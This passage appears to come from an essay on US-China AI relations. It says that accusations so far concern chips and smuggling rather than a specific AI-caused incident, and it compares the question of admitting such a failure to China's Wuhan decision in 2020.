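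These accusations were about chips, smuggling and a general danger, not a specific incident in which one power's AI system had seriously harmed the other. So neither government had to decide whether to admit a failure to a rival that would use the admission against it, a decision China faced over Wuhan in January 2020. As of early December 2026, neither is known to have faced that decision over AI.
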